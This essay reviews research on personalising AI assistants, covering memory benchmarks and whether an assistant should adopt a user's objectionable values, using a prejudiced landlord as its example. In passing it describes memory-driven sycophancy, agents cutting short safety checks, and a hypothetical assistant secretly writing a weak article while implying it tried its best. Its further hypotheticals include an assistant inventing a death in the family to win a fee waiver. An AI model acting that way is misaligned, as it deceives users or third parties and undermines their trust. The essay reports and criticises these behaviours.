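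*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) similarly reports that fitting a message encouraging behaviour change to the recipient's personality did not detectably improve ratings of that message. However, people who received more of these fitted messages found them more personal and appropriate overall.

### Do people get better results?

An answer can help someone without pleasing her, so it matters whether a fitted assistant helps people do better at their tasks. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people answered questions from a professional certification exam with an assistant's help. A version fitted to their level of expertise moderately improved their results and made the work feel less demanding. Non-experts preferred its detailed examples and explanations when they had enough time, but got less out of them when they were rushed. A profile that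 recorded only a person's expertise would miss this effect of time pressure.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) tested an assistant that offers help without being asked. Participants got 62 per cent of their tasks right when its support fitted their user model, 55 per cent when it adapted at random, and 51 per cent when it was mismatched. These results don't show how fitted support would compare with a well-designed default.

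An average gain can also hide large losses for some users. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) had language models decide, on a user's behalf, whether to grant requests for access. Personalising the decisions raised their agreement with the user's own by an average of 4.0 percentage points for one model and 2.6 for another. The change for individual users ranged from a 33-point fall to a 55-point rise.

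An accurate profile can make an assistant's answers worse too. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents with truthful memories of a user gave sycophantic answers in roughly 37 to 45 per cent of test cases, compared with 19 per cent for agents without memory. The agents also used memories in unrelated tasks. A man's fondness for a football club is useful when he is buying his nephew a present, but it shouldn't affect an assessment of the club as an investment.

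Tailoring seems most likely to help when the assistant needs a particular fact, such as which underwater camera the user owns, because it can save them from looking it up or typing it again. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) asked 20 people about ChatGPT's personalisation in software work, and they generally liked it when it reduced effort or brought in relevant information. Some who were planning a project found it unhelpful because they already knew what they wanted.

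### The autonomy argument

The case for letting people control their own tools doesn't depend on large gains in ratings. Kirk and colleagues count autonomy as a benefit of personalization because a user with more control comes to see the assistant as "my technology". They admit this may seem odd, since much has been written about how recommender systems and tailored advertising undermine autonomy. They draw a comparison with content moderation, where some people argue that users should choose what they see, apart from the most harmful and illegal material, even if others would find their choices offensive.

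A second reason is that people have different values. Suppose two sisters separately ask whether their father should move into a care home. One believes children owe their parents care at home, and the other believes nobody should have to give up her job to provide it. An assistant fitted to each sister can reason from her own convictions, while a shared default has to favour one view or adopt neither. But the sisters must decide together, and each may start that conversation more certain of her view than before. Kirk and colleagues point out that adapting to someone's culture doesn't rule out showing them several points of view.

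The autonomy argument is also an objection to letting a few developers and raters decide how an assistant treats everyone. *PRISM-X* suggests another remedy, since ratings from a much more varied group brought most of the improvement without any individual tailoring. That may be enough for someone whose complaint is about quality, but it only slightly helps someone who objects to strangers deciding how her assistant talks to her about religion, because it just raises the number of strangers from 100 to 1,500.

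Controlling an assistant takes work, however, and some users have to do more of it than others. Users who are already happy with the defaults don't have to change anything. Kirk and colleagues worry that minority communities would have to spend the most time correcting their assistants, and that the developer would benefit from this labour without paying for it.

### Unreflective, inferred and outdated preferences

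Critics can reply that an assistant does little for someone's autonomy by following her preferences if they aren't really her own. Gabriel mentions the case of people who have had little and learn to want little, and philosophers call such preferences adaptive. A young woman from a family in which nobody has been to university may ask only for jobs near home that need no degree. An assistant that learns this pattern will stop mentioning other jobs.

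The access study provides rare evidence of how firm people's choices are. It records 611 cases in which a model's decision differed from the user's first one. When asked again, users sided with the model in 49 per cent of cases and against it in 42 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. Those who had first allowed access switched to the model's stricter decision 60 per cent of the time, while those who had refused switched to a more lenient one only 27 per cent of the time. Seeing the model's decision may have swayed them, so their second choices aren't necessarily better. But an assistant that had learned only their first choices would have learned many that they were willing to change.

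Shared defaults have the same problem, because they also come from quick ratings, given by other people. Circumstances shaped the young woman's wishes, but that doesn't entitle a developer to replace them, since circumstances shaped the developer's wishes too. She needs an assistant that keeps mentioning the jobs that require a degree and leaves the choice to her. That is a reason to personalise the advice without narrowing the options, though such an assistant is harder to build than a system that predicts what she will click.

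A different objection to inference is that it can adapt an assistant to a person without her having chosen anything, as when the assistant concludes from a woman's messages that she is religious and changes its answers. Participants in *PRISM-X* shared this unease, giving methods that rely on stated preferences or ratings an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences. They liked inference from psychological traits or bodily responses least. Chat history came in between, because they thought it useful but felt that it reduced their autonomy.

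One argument for inferring what users want is that most people don't want to fill in a questionnaire before asking for a recipe, and friends learn about each other without one. A user can also endorse an inference afterwards if she can see it. ChatGPT's shift from saved notes to a profile built in the background goes against the preference these participants expressed, though it may well be more useful to them. Whether it respects their autonomy depends largely on how much of the profile they can read and correct.

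Even preferences that someone stated deliberately can go out of date. A boy might tell his homework assistant at 13 that he hates maths, and at 15 still be getting science explanations with the algebra taken out. Neither he nor the assistant then has a chance to find out that he has changed.

Memory systems already struggle with changes simpler than a change of heart. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested memory on facts that get revised. When the system had no step for resolving updates, 70.3 per cent of prompts contained an outdated fact. Keeping only the current version solved this, provided the system recognised which old fact a new remark replaced. In open conversation, the methods they tested caught at most 6.2 per cent of these replacements. A change of heart is even harder to detect, because people rarely announce one.

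Some evidence suggests that what people want from AI changes slowly. When Kirk and colleagues showed the *PRISM-X* participants what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although nearly half made edits, mostly small. But people tend to stand by their own words, and their wishes about an assistant's manner are probably more stable than some other preferences, such as a teenager's liking for a school subject.

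Sometimes a person is right to stick with what they wanted in the past, as the gambler's promise to his sister shows. But the boy needs an assistant that occasionally gives him an equation to see how he does with it.

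## How can one tell whether an assistant serves a particular user well?

A developer could measure in several ways how well the homework assistant serves the boy who said at 13 that he hates maths. Checking that the assistant still has the remark on file takes a second and shows very little. Asking him at 18 what he thinks of the help he got would show far more, but by then the developer will have replaced the assistant several times. The table lists these and other measures roughly in order of difficulty.

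| Measure | Question to ask about the boy | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Does the assistant have his remark about maths? | The remark |
| Prediction | Which of two explanations would he pick? | His actual choices |
| Adherence | Do its explanations respect his dislike of maths? | His stated wishes |
| Task completion | Does he get his physics homework right? | An answer key |
| Satisfaction | How does he rate the help that evening? | His rating |
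| Endorsement on reflection | At 18, is he glad it taught him that way? | His later, considered view |
| Life over months | Is he better off than with a different assistant? | Similar boys who used another one |

Researchers have built benchmarks (sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) for the easier measures. In some, a language model plays the user, which also produces a kind of satisfaction score. The last two measures need real people and a long wait.

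### Remembering a user and inferring her wishes

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark for which GPT-4o invented 20 people and wrote more than 180 histories of their chats with an assistant, some a million tokens long. The people's preferences change over time. For example, one loves Italian food until she finds out that she is allergic to gluten. The model under test receives a history and a new message from the user, then picks the best of four replies. The wrong replies sound reasonable but overlook something the user has said or follow a preference they have since dropped.

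Guessing would score 25 per cent on this test, and the best models of spring 2025 scored about 52 per cent. The 15 models averaged 72 per cent on questions about why a preference had changed, but only 43 per cent on recommending something that fitted the user's current preference. Eleven of them scored below 40 per cent when they had to apply what they had learned about one part of the user's life to another. In one example, a user likes her yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule and later mentions that she has no time to cook. The correct reply suggests weekly bento deliveries.

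A real woman who likes regular yoga might not want regular bento. Three annotators checked 90 of the items and judged the reply marked correct to be the best in 90 per cent of cases, so even an assistant that read these histories perfectly might lose some marks. The 2025 scores are also out of date, since developers have replaced most of the models.

Many users in *PersonaMem* say what they like, but *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) hides most preferences inside ordinary requests, because people mostly treat chatbots as tools and seldom describe themselves. For example, a user might ask for help polishing an email that mentions what she eats. The benchmark has 1,000 invented users with over 20,000 preferences in total. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored 37 to 48 per cent. A much smaller open model reached 53 per cent after training on similar data, and 55 per cent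 when the researchers trained it to keep a 2,000-token note on each user instead of rereading a 32,000-token history.

Accuracy fell for preferences that ran against the stereotype of the user's background. The models had apparently filled gaps with what people with that background usually like, which fails the users whom a shared default already serves badly. The results for the trained model also need some caution. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, and three copies of its chat version graded the free-text answers, so the smaller model may partly have learned the assumptions in GPT-5's output about how people reveal information about themselves.

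### Recognising a good answer and giving one

*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses profiles of ten users derived from PRISM, the 2023 dataset behind *PRISM-X*. A language model wrote these users' conversations with an assistant on about 20 subjects, including films and flights. The users reveal their preferences gradually as they refine their requests. To resemble real chat, one version of the conversations adds vague references and users who contradict themselves.

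Each multiple-choice question has eight options, one for every combination of whether the reply completes the task, fits the user's preferences and sounds confident. Human experts who read the history chose the right option 97.75 per cent of the time. Kimi-K2.5, the best model on the tidy histories, scored 88.2 per cent.

However, six of the eight options fail the task or waver, so a model can reject them without knowing anything about the user and then has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly between the other two. Measured from that baseline instead of 12.5 per cent, Kimi's score is about three-quarters of the way to perfect. Some questions also come before the user has revealed any relevant preference. These directly measure how much a model can get right through general good sense.

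PERMA has a more demanding test, in which the assistant writes its own answer. A language model with access to the true preferences plays the user and corrects the assistant until an answer completes the task and fits every preference. When paired with the small model GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS picked the right option 81.1 per cent of the time but satisfied the simulated user at the first attempt only 54.8 per cent of the time. When a request drew on several subjects at once, these figures fell to 73.2 and 30.6 per cent.

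One correction often helped, and MemOS satisfied the simulated user within two turns in 80.1 per cent of single-subject cases. But a user who has to correct her assistant that often is doing much of the work that memory was meant to spare her. GPT-4o-mini was already an old model in 2026, and Liu and colleagues report no conversational results for stronger models, so the gap between choosing and writing may be smaller in current products.

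### Fifteen simulated months

Most of what an agent could learn about a person is in her purchases, messages and exercise records rather than her chats. Researchers can't get these records because they are private, so *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates 15 months of them for each of ten invented people. Each person's record covers 16 apps and holds about 1,770 events, or 2.2 million tokens. No entry describes the person directly, so a memory system has to work out from repeated entries that, for example, she walks by the lake at weekends, and notice if she stops.

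The researchers test each system every three months. It fills in blanks in a profile of the user, and it also does things for her, such as setting the filters on a search or reminding her of a routine. Another language model marks each blank on whether the answer has the central fact (`core`, 0 or 1) and how much supporting detail it has (`detail`, 0 to 2):

`s = 0.8 × core + 0.2 × (detail / 2)`

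If a woman starts her walk at 06:30 and the system writes 06:35, it gets 1 for the core and 1 for detail, and so scores 0.9. If it writes "Saturdays" when she walks on Saturdays and Sundays, it gets 0 for the core.

Between the first test and the last, profile scores fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points, depending on the memory system. Preferences accounted for most of the fall. One user's liking for self-paced technical white papers appeared in a single email. A system called SimpleMem reported it correctly for three quarters, then lost it as entries about workshops and cooking accumulated, and described him as someone who learns by doing. Systems that merge and summarise old entries were prone to this kind of error. They also had trouble replacing preferences that had changed, and one system's score on such updates fell from 89 to 39 per cent.

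Performance at acting on the user's behalf held up better as the history grew, and four of the five systems improved slightly. Habits were an exception. The systems scored 52 to 57 per cent when asked about a habit by name, but only 5 to 10 per cent when given a situation that should have prompted a reminder. For example, given "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured", they were supposed to remind the user of her weekly budget review at 9:30. Xie and colleagues treat a missing reminder as a failure, which assumes that the user wants one. Some people would find it helpful and others intolerable, and the benchmark does not distinguish between them.

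### Learning from the user's reactions

Another limit of PersonaMem, PERMA and DynamicMem is that the history is written before the test, so the assistant cannot influence it. A real assistant partly shapes the evidence it learns from, as the boy's assistant does when it leaves out the algebra.

MemPABench, the benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has each agent build its own history with a simulated user over 94 live sessions spread across four fictional months. The user shows how she likes to be helped only through her reactions, such as objecting to a reminder she never asked for. The agent has to learn 14 preferences, such as how long its replies should be and whether it may act without asking, and learn them separately for work and private life. In five further sessions, which the researchers script, something goes wrong and she changes her mind about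 one of these preferences.

At the end, the agent faces a choice about each preference in each setting, and the researchers count how often it matches what the user wants. Random choice would score 45.2 per cent. Agents without memory averaged 49.6 per cent. Three memory systems that search a store of past exchanges scored no better, because the search mostly returned what the user and agent had done together and seldom how the user had felt about it. A plain text file of notes, which the agent read in full every time, raised the average to 59.2 per cent. With the file, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 58.0 per cent, and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, averaged 62.5 per cent, though with four simulated users that difference may be chance.

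An average like this can hide an agent's failure to adapt to the setting. Suppose a user wants terse replies at work and detailed ones at home. An agent that is terse everywhere scores 50 per cent. Li and colleagues therefore also look at the preferences that differ between work and home, and give credit only when the agent gets both right, so the terse agent scores 0. By this measure, agents using the text file scored 14.4 per cent, while those with no memory scored 21.8 per cent. In one case, a user wanted to deal with one task at a time in private life, but the agent recorded this as a general rule and applied it at work.

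The researchers also told the agents what the user wanted. The agents then chose correctly 99 per cent of the time, but for five settings, including terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 60 per cent of the replies carried out the choice well. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Even a perfect memory wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from habits the model acquired in training.

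MemPABench measures how an agent treats its user, while *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it completes the user's tasks. The test follows 20 invented users through 25 sessions each. A user explains once how she likes something done, such as posting an update to her household, and later asks for it without repeating the details. Programs then check what the agent did in the apps, so the results depend less on a language model's judgment. With its own memory, the coding agent Claude Code carried out about 72 per cent of individual steps correctly but completed only 22 per cent of the sessions that involved operating apps. An agent can find a restaurant, choose a time and send the invitations, and still fail the session because it didn't account for a guest who no longer eats meat.

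Across all session types, Claude Code's memory succeeded 20.6 per cent of the time and the researchers' own trained memory system 40.8 per cent. When the agent received exactly the right memories, it completed 84 per cent of the app sessions, so most of the shortfall comes from what the systems store and retrieve.

Doing well on one of these tests only weakly predicts doing well on another. *PersonaTree* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) ran the same memory systems through six benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 Mini writing the answers. Mem0, a widely used system, scored 87.0 on a benchmark about preferences, 71.7 on one about recalling past chats, 49.1 on one about understanding a person and 18.8 on one that goes beyond factual recall. Different scoring rules explain part of the spread, but the systems' ranking also changes. Simple search through old conversations scored lower than Mem0 on the preferences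 benchmark but higher on the one that goes beyond factual recall.

### Personal facts where they don't belong

Most memory benchmarks reward an assistant for using what it has stored, so an assistant could score well by mentioning its user's life at every opportunity. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for two faults that can result. The first is cross-domain leakage, in which a memory affects an answer to which it is irrelevant. The worst cases involved memories about education affecting answers about health. For example, a woman who once mentioned failing her exams might ask about her blood pressure and get a simplified answer. The second fault is sycophancy, in which a user's stored belief changes an answer that should be the same for everybody.

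Each test case consists of a few stored memories and a question. A language model scores the answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and scores of 3 and above count as failures. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 per cent for leakage and 97 per cent for sycophancy. Nearly all the models share the weakness. However, the researchers ran an automated search for cases that made several models fail and kept the most effective ones, so the rates do not estimate how often a user would encounter these failures in ordinary use.

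Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 cases in which the assistant should use its memory, so that a model couldn't pass by ignoring memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on leakage and sycophancy, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. A developer could make either model look like the better personal assistant by reporting only one of these abilities.

Misplaced memories matter more when the assistant can act. In tests of agents with honest users, *Beyond Similarity* found that memory raised the rate at which agents chose bad settings for tools from 5.1 per cent to over 50 per cent. For example, an agent that remembers its user hates waiting might cut short a safety check at his work. The same paper offers some evidence that better filtering can help without weakening recall. A small program that checks each memory against the current task before the model reads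 it cut leakage in one agent from 27.0 to 3.5 per cent, and the agent's score on a recall benchmark rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

### Invented users and AI judges

Benchmarks that simulate user satisfaction have a language model play the user. In MemPABench, Gemini 3.8 Flash rates how well the agent met the user's wishes, first as the user and then as an impartial judge. The two ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 90 per cent of cases. Because the same model gave both, this agreement is limited evidence that the ratings are accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated 418 of the test sessions, and Li and colleagues take its ratings as a sign that the agreement reflects what the agent did. Two people checked a sample of the simulated user's reactions and found that 99.3 per cent conveyed the intended preference.

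These results show that the judge applies the rules consistently, but not whether a real person with those preferences would react the same way. The four users in MemPABench are characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with new names and workplaces so that the models can't recognise them. The disguise worked, since a model that tried to guess a user's preferences from the disguised profile did hardly better than chance. But MemPABench includes some invented preferences where the scripts gave no clue, and sitcom characters are more consistent, and more rigid about their routines, than most people. PERMA's 97.75 per cent and PersonaMem's check of 90 items have the same limit, since they show that human readers agree with the answer key for an invented life.

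A high score with a simulated user whose preferences are fixed may overstate how well an assistant can predict real people, who are less stable. The study of access decisions found this instability when users were asked a second time.

A good test would compare the AI judge's choices with those of the person it represents. Suppose a woman chooses between pairs of answers and, a month later, makes the same choice 80 per cent of the time. That is about the best any judge could do. Guessing would match 50 per cent of her choices, so a judge that predicts 70 per cent has made two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. The test also needs a judge with no information about her. If that judge gets 65 per cent right because most people like the same answers, her profile has added only five percentage points.

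### Satisfied and badly served

Even a perfect stand-in for the user would reproduce her ratings, and ratings can point the wrong way. Suppose the boy gives explanations without algebra an average of 4.6 out of 5 and explanations with an equation 2.6. One assistant always leaves the algebra out, so its average is 4.6. Another includes an equation one time in five:

`0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 4.2`

The assistant that always avoids algebra scores higher on satisfaction. It also scores higher on adherence because it respects the boy's dislike every time, and the two assistants tie on recall. But by 16, he can follow the equations in a physics course only if he has used the other assistant. If practice raises his rating of equations from 2.6 to 4.0, that assistant's average rises to about 4.5, which is still lower. A developer that chose by ratings would pick the assistant that avoids algebra and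 never find out that it had left the boy unable to follow the physics course.

Dropping physics is a loss only if the boy would have wanted the choice, so his view on reflection matters. A tester could ask him at 18, showing him examples of both ways of teaching without telling him which one he had. His answer would be better evidence than the ratings he gave as a tired 14-year-old, but not conclusive, because people tend to defend the path they took, and a boy who never got as far as physics may not know what he missed.

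Comparing how people's lives go avoids some of that difficulty. The tester assigns people at random to one assistant or the other and follows them for months, tracking outcomes they care about, such as whether they kept up their running or finished their course. Chance and circumstances affect these outcomes far more than an assistant does, so the groups have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,600 people in each group. The DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues had about a fifth as many in each group and lasted less than a week. Over a year, the developer would probably change the model several times, so it would be hard to tell which version had helped.

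A shorter trial can still measure more than satisfaction if it tracks an outcome that changes sooner. The boy's tester could have him solve a few equations in September and similar ones in December, both times without the assistant, and see whether he does any better.

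## Should an assistant adopt a user's values when they are morally objectionable?

Recall, adherence and satisfaction measure what an assistant does for its user, so an assistant could score well on all three by helping a landlord keep Muslims out of his flats. Suppose he owns six flats and has made it clear, over months of chats, that he doesn't like letting to Muslims. He asks his assistant to write to all his tenants about a rent rise, draft an opinion piece for the local paper, advise him about a flat that has stood empty for two months, and finally screen the 40 applications that arrive when he advertises it again.

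Whether the assistant should adopt the landlord's values depends on what "adopt" means. An assistant can understand a value, speak in its terms, give advice based on it, or act on it, and each of his requests illustrates one of these.

### Understanding and speaking

Understanding a value means being able to predict what someone who holds it will want, say or object to. An assistant hardly needs that understanding to write a letter for a prejudiced landlord who is raising every rent from £900 to £945, since Mr Rahman should get the same letter as Mr Price. But suppose the landlord wants to add a paragraph about cooking smells to Mr Rahman's copy. An assistant that knows the landlord's views can ask whether any neighbour has complained, while one that doesn't will correct the spelling and send the letter. Keeping assistants ignorant of objectionable values would therefore make them easier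 to misuse.

An assistant's understanding of a user can still do harm if it is wrong or used in the wrong context. Kirk and colleagues worry about systems that sort people into categories without their consent. A landlord who once complained about a Muslim tenant with rent arrears may have nothing against Muslims, and an assistant that has classified him as a bigot will misread his later requests. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes an example of the second problem from the rules OpenAI published in October 2026. A user who has told ChatGPT she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, and according to the article, ChatGPT should mention only dietary restrictions. By the same reasoning, an assistant should keep the landlord's opinions out of his letters.

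A landlord might ask an assistant to write an opinion piece arguing that the law should let owners choose tenants by religion. The assistant has to present the landlord's reasons as he would, but this doesn't commit it to the argument, just as a ghostwriter need not believe what a client publishes. The piece appears under the landlord's name, and readers can write in to disagree.

When a user wants help expressing an objectionable opinion, the content of the piece and the number of copies both matter. A case for changing the law is different from a page of abuse about Muslims, and one signed article is different from 300 comments under invented names. Kirk and colleagues list as malicious uses both a model that writes misogynistic comments to post on forums and one that debates against women's rights on its user's behalf. The comments are plainly abuse. Arguing against women's rights is offensive,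 but people do it lawfully in their own names, so getting help with it is less clearly misuse, unless the other side thinks it is debating a person.

### Advising and acting

The flat has been empty for two months, which has cost the landlord £1,890 at the new rent. An assistant that bases its advice on his dislike of Muslims treats "no Muslims" as a fixed condition and suggests advertising where few Muslims will look. It could instead base its advice on something else he wants, such as rent paid on time, and remind him that he turned down a couple with good references in March. It would understand him equally well in both cases, but it would count his dislike as a reason only in the first. Advice could also lead to harm more directly than the opinion piece, because the landlord reading it chooses the tenant.

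He might also ask whether Muslim tenants are more likely to pay late. That is a question of fact, so the assistant should give him the same answer it would give Mr Rahman. An assistant can consider what a user cares about without adopting the user's beliefs about how other people behave.

When the assistant screens applicants, it acts as the landlord's agent. Suppose it has learned from his past decisions about 80 applicants, in which he accepted 12 of the 60 who weren't Muslim (20 per cent) and 1 of the 20 who were (5 per cent). If it predicts his choices accurately, it will rank Muslims lower. Deleting religion from the data won't stop this, because names and previous addresses carry much of the same information. The landlord never has to tell the assistant to discriminate. If 40 new people apply and he receives a shortlist of ten, the other thirty never find out why they weren't on it.

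A tester could measure how much of his prejudice the agent has taken over. She would send identical applications under two names, Daniel Hughes and Yusuf Ahmed, to an agent with the landlord's profile and to the same agent without it, and calculate

`D = (h_1 − a_1) − (h_0 − a_0)`

Here `h` is the percentage of applications that the agent shortlists under the name Hughes, and `a` is the percentage under the name Ahmed. The subscript 1 means with the profile, and 0 means without it. If the agent shortlists 55 per cent for Hughes and 30 per cent for Ahmed with the profile, and 50 and 48 per cent without it, then D is 25 − 2, or 23 percentage points. The other 2 points are a bias that the model has even without the landlord's profile.

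Turning a tenant away because of his religion is illegal in Britain and the United States, with some exceptions, such as for certain owners who live in the same building. But the law can't be the whole reason the screening is worse than the article, because the landlord's article is a case for changing that law, and judging whether the change would be good requires reasons beyond the law itself. The better reason is that the applicants lose a home they had as good a claim to as anyone else, without a chance to respond.

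### Values that are unpopular but burden nobody else

A retired woman who lives alone might believe that music is sinful and want an assistant that never recommends a concert, finds her a café with no radio playing, and helps her write to her sister about why she gave away her piano. Most people would find this sad or silly. An assistant can still adopt her belief, and even act on it, because she bears the consequences and accepts them.

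Popularity is therefore a poor test of whether an assistant should adopt a user's values, since most people in the landlord's town may share his dislike and almost nobody shares hers. Offence is a poor test too, because the letter may well offend her sister. An effect on someone else is not enough to rule out a user's values either, because the piano shop also loses a customer. The shop had no claim to her custom, whereas the applicants have a claim to be judged on their references and income.

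The same belief can start to burden other people when her circumstances change. If she is raising a nine-year-old granddaughter and asks the assistant to turn down a place in the school choir, the belief also limits the girl. Guardians have wide freedom in how they bring up children, so the assistant should probably still write the note. If she becomes a school governor and asks for a plan to remove music from the timetable, the assistant should write her a proposal to put to the other governors, but if she asks it to fill in the timetable, it shouldn't quietly leave music out.

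### Four positions and the best case for each

One position is that an assistant should be a neutral tool. Nobody expects a word processor to refuse to type the landlord's article. OpenAI has come close to this view. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced version of its public rules for model behaviour, called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI gives the best argument for neutrality in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it says, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. For example, OpenAI says the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user wants one, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

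Another model is the professional, who serves clients she may dislike but keeps to the limits of her role. A solicitor will draw up a will for a man who leaves everything to one son because the other married a Muslim, but a letting agent in Britain can't lawfully follow the same man's instruction to turn Muslim tenants away. The argument for this model is that people with ugly opinions also need wills, rent letters and medical advice, and that a client who knows his adviser is on his side is more likely to listen when she tells him something unwelcome. One of the usual limits is honesty towards outsiders. Clubic describes an example in the October rules in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. When ChatGPT finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, it may not invent a death in the family and has to report that it failed.

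Gabriel and colleagues, whose assistant is "loyal but not too loyal", include people other than the user in their definition of alignment. The applicants for the flat therefore count even though they aren't part of the conversation. The argument is that they didn't agree to the assistant's loyalty to the landlord and can't instruct it, so nobody will represent their interests unless the assistant is designed to. This approach also lets the assistant weigh how much each person stands to lose. The landlord loses little if the agent ignores religion when it screens applicants, since he may see his tenant twice a year, while an applicant may lose the only flat near her work. If the assistant refused to help with the article, the user would lose his part in a public argument, whereas any one reader loses very little if it helps.

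The fourth position is that an assistant has moral views of its own and may dissent. Rules can't cover everything. The landlord might ask for a reference for Mr Rahman that contains nothing false but is so unenthusiastic that no other landlord will take him. Few rulebooks mention such a letter, but a decent secretary would object to typing it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which he says emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision widened the difference.

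An assistant that objects to a request can say so and then help, or it can openly decline. It could also deliberately write the landlord a weak article and let him believe it was the best available, or report him to the council. The weak article is the worst of these options, even if his cause is bad, because a user who can't trust the assistant to try can't trust it with anything else. The assistant rarely knows enough to justify reporting him, since he may be a novelist, a student of housing law or just angry.

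The positions would handle the landlord's requests roughly as follows.

| Position | Rent letter | Opinion piece | Advice on the empty flat | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tool | Writes it | Writes it | Treats his dislike as a condition | Screens by religion if he wants |
| Professional | Writes it | Writes it if it is lawful | Explains the law and looks for reliable tenants | Ignores religion |
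| Loyal but not too loyal | Writes it | Writes the argument but no abuse | Weighs the applicants' interests too | Ignores religion |
| Own moral view | Writes it | May object or decline | Tells him it thinks he is wrong | Ignores religion |

Only a strictly neutral tool would screen by religion, and all four would write the letter. They disagree mainly about the article and the advice.

### Complicity, paternalism and uniformity

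The problem with neutrality is complicity, or sharing responsibility for a wrong by helping with it. If 10,000 landlords use the same agent to screen tenants, and each turns away three Muslims a year out of prejudice, one design decision could protect 30,000 people a year. The decision matters at that scale even though, as a defender of neutrality can reply, any one landlord could go through the applications himself in ten minutes. A company that makes pens doesn't face such a decision, because pens don't select tenants.

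The complicity argument can also rule out too much. The rent letter helps a prejudiced landlord stay in business, but if any help at all made the assistant complicit, it couldn't even convert his measurements from feet to metres. The assistant is complicit only if its help contributes to the wrong. The letter doesn't help him keep Muslims out, but help with screening tenants would, because that is how he excludes them. Advice may or may not contribute, depending on whether the assistant treats his dislike of Muslims as a reason for what it recommends.

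People who object to an assistant with moral views of its own often call it paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with someone for his own good, so refusing to screen applicants by religion isn't paternalistic, because the refusal protects the applicants. Adding a paragraph on tolerance to a letter about £45 is paternalistic. Advice is a mixed case. The assistant can tell the landlord that his policy is illegal and has probably helped to cost him £1,890, which he would want to know, and it can add once that he is judging people he hasn't met. If it repeats that criticism every time he opens the app, he will switch to a different assistant and won't hear any of its advice.

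OpenAI's current rules contain a similar compromise, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model should consider how a user might respond to information or consequences she has overlooked, and may point out that she could regret an angry email. But it shouldn't act on its guess about her eventual choice as if she had already made it. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people when they are being idiots and then letting them. The rule is sensible for the email, where most of the harm would fall on the sender. It is less helpful when the harm falls on other people, because what the landlord does now matters more to the applicants than what he might decide on reflection.

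The risk of moral uniformity is a stronger objection than paternalism to giving an assistant its own moral views. A priest or teacher with firm opinions influences a few hundred people, and the next town has a different priest, whereas a model with firm opinions gives the same ones to hundreds of millions. In England, sex between men was a crime until 1967. An assistant with the moral outlook of most English people in 1955 would have declined to help write a pamphlet for reform, or added a warning about public decency, for every reformer in the country. This is a good reason to let assistants write and argue in terms of values that most people reject. It is a weaker reason to let them act on those values, because the reformers needed to publish and persuade, not to deprive anyone of a home.

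Personalisation has an opposite danger, which Kirk and colleagues call polarisation. A model that repeatedly gives a person narrow answers may reinforce his political or cultural stance and leave him with less understanding of other people's lives. If the landlord's assistant puts every answer in his terms, even when he asks out of curiosity, he may never see the best reply to his article. An assistant can avoid this by writing the article he asked for and also telling him what a critic will say, which most people who write for a newspaper would want anyway.

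### When the value harms the user

A value can also be objectionable because it harms the person who holds it. Suppose a young woman tells her assistant that hunger is a virtue and asks it to hold her to eating as little as possible. Nobody else is harmed, so the reasoning that applied to the woman who gave up music would let the assistant agree. That might be right for a religious fast of a few days. But if she continues for three months, she may be seriously ill, and the illness may be why she values hunger.

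Suppose a user who considers hunger a virtue asks for meal plans to help her fast. A neutral tool would write them, but a professional such as a dietitian would not, because she owes her client care as well as obedience. Gabriel and colleagues' definition of an aligned assistant also gives a reason to refuse, since it requires the assistant to benefit its user. It is harder to tell whether the fasting is a sign of illness. Without deciding whether hunger is a virtue, the assistant can ask how long she has been doing this, whether she chose it with anyone else, and whether she can stop.

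Clubic reports an example from OpenAI's new rules that involves a smaller harm. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later he asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should ask nothing. This approach would also work well for the man who promised his sister he would stop gambling, at least on the first Saturday, but one question is far too little when the user is starving.

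### Law, the developer and the user

Someone also has to decide which of these positions an assistant will follow. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, each set by a different authority. Formal regulation prohibits severely harmful content, such as incitement to genocide or child abuse material. Within the law, each model provider sets further limits at its discretion, which may rest on business ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. Within both sets of limits, users can make their own choices, such as the reading level and style of answers. A lower tier can never override a higher one. In their 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues called the first tier's restrictions immutable, the second's optional, and the third's tailored to the individual.

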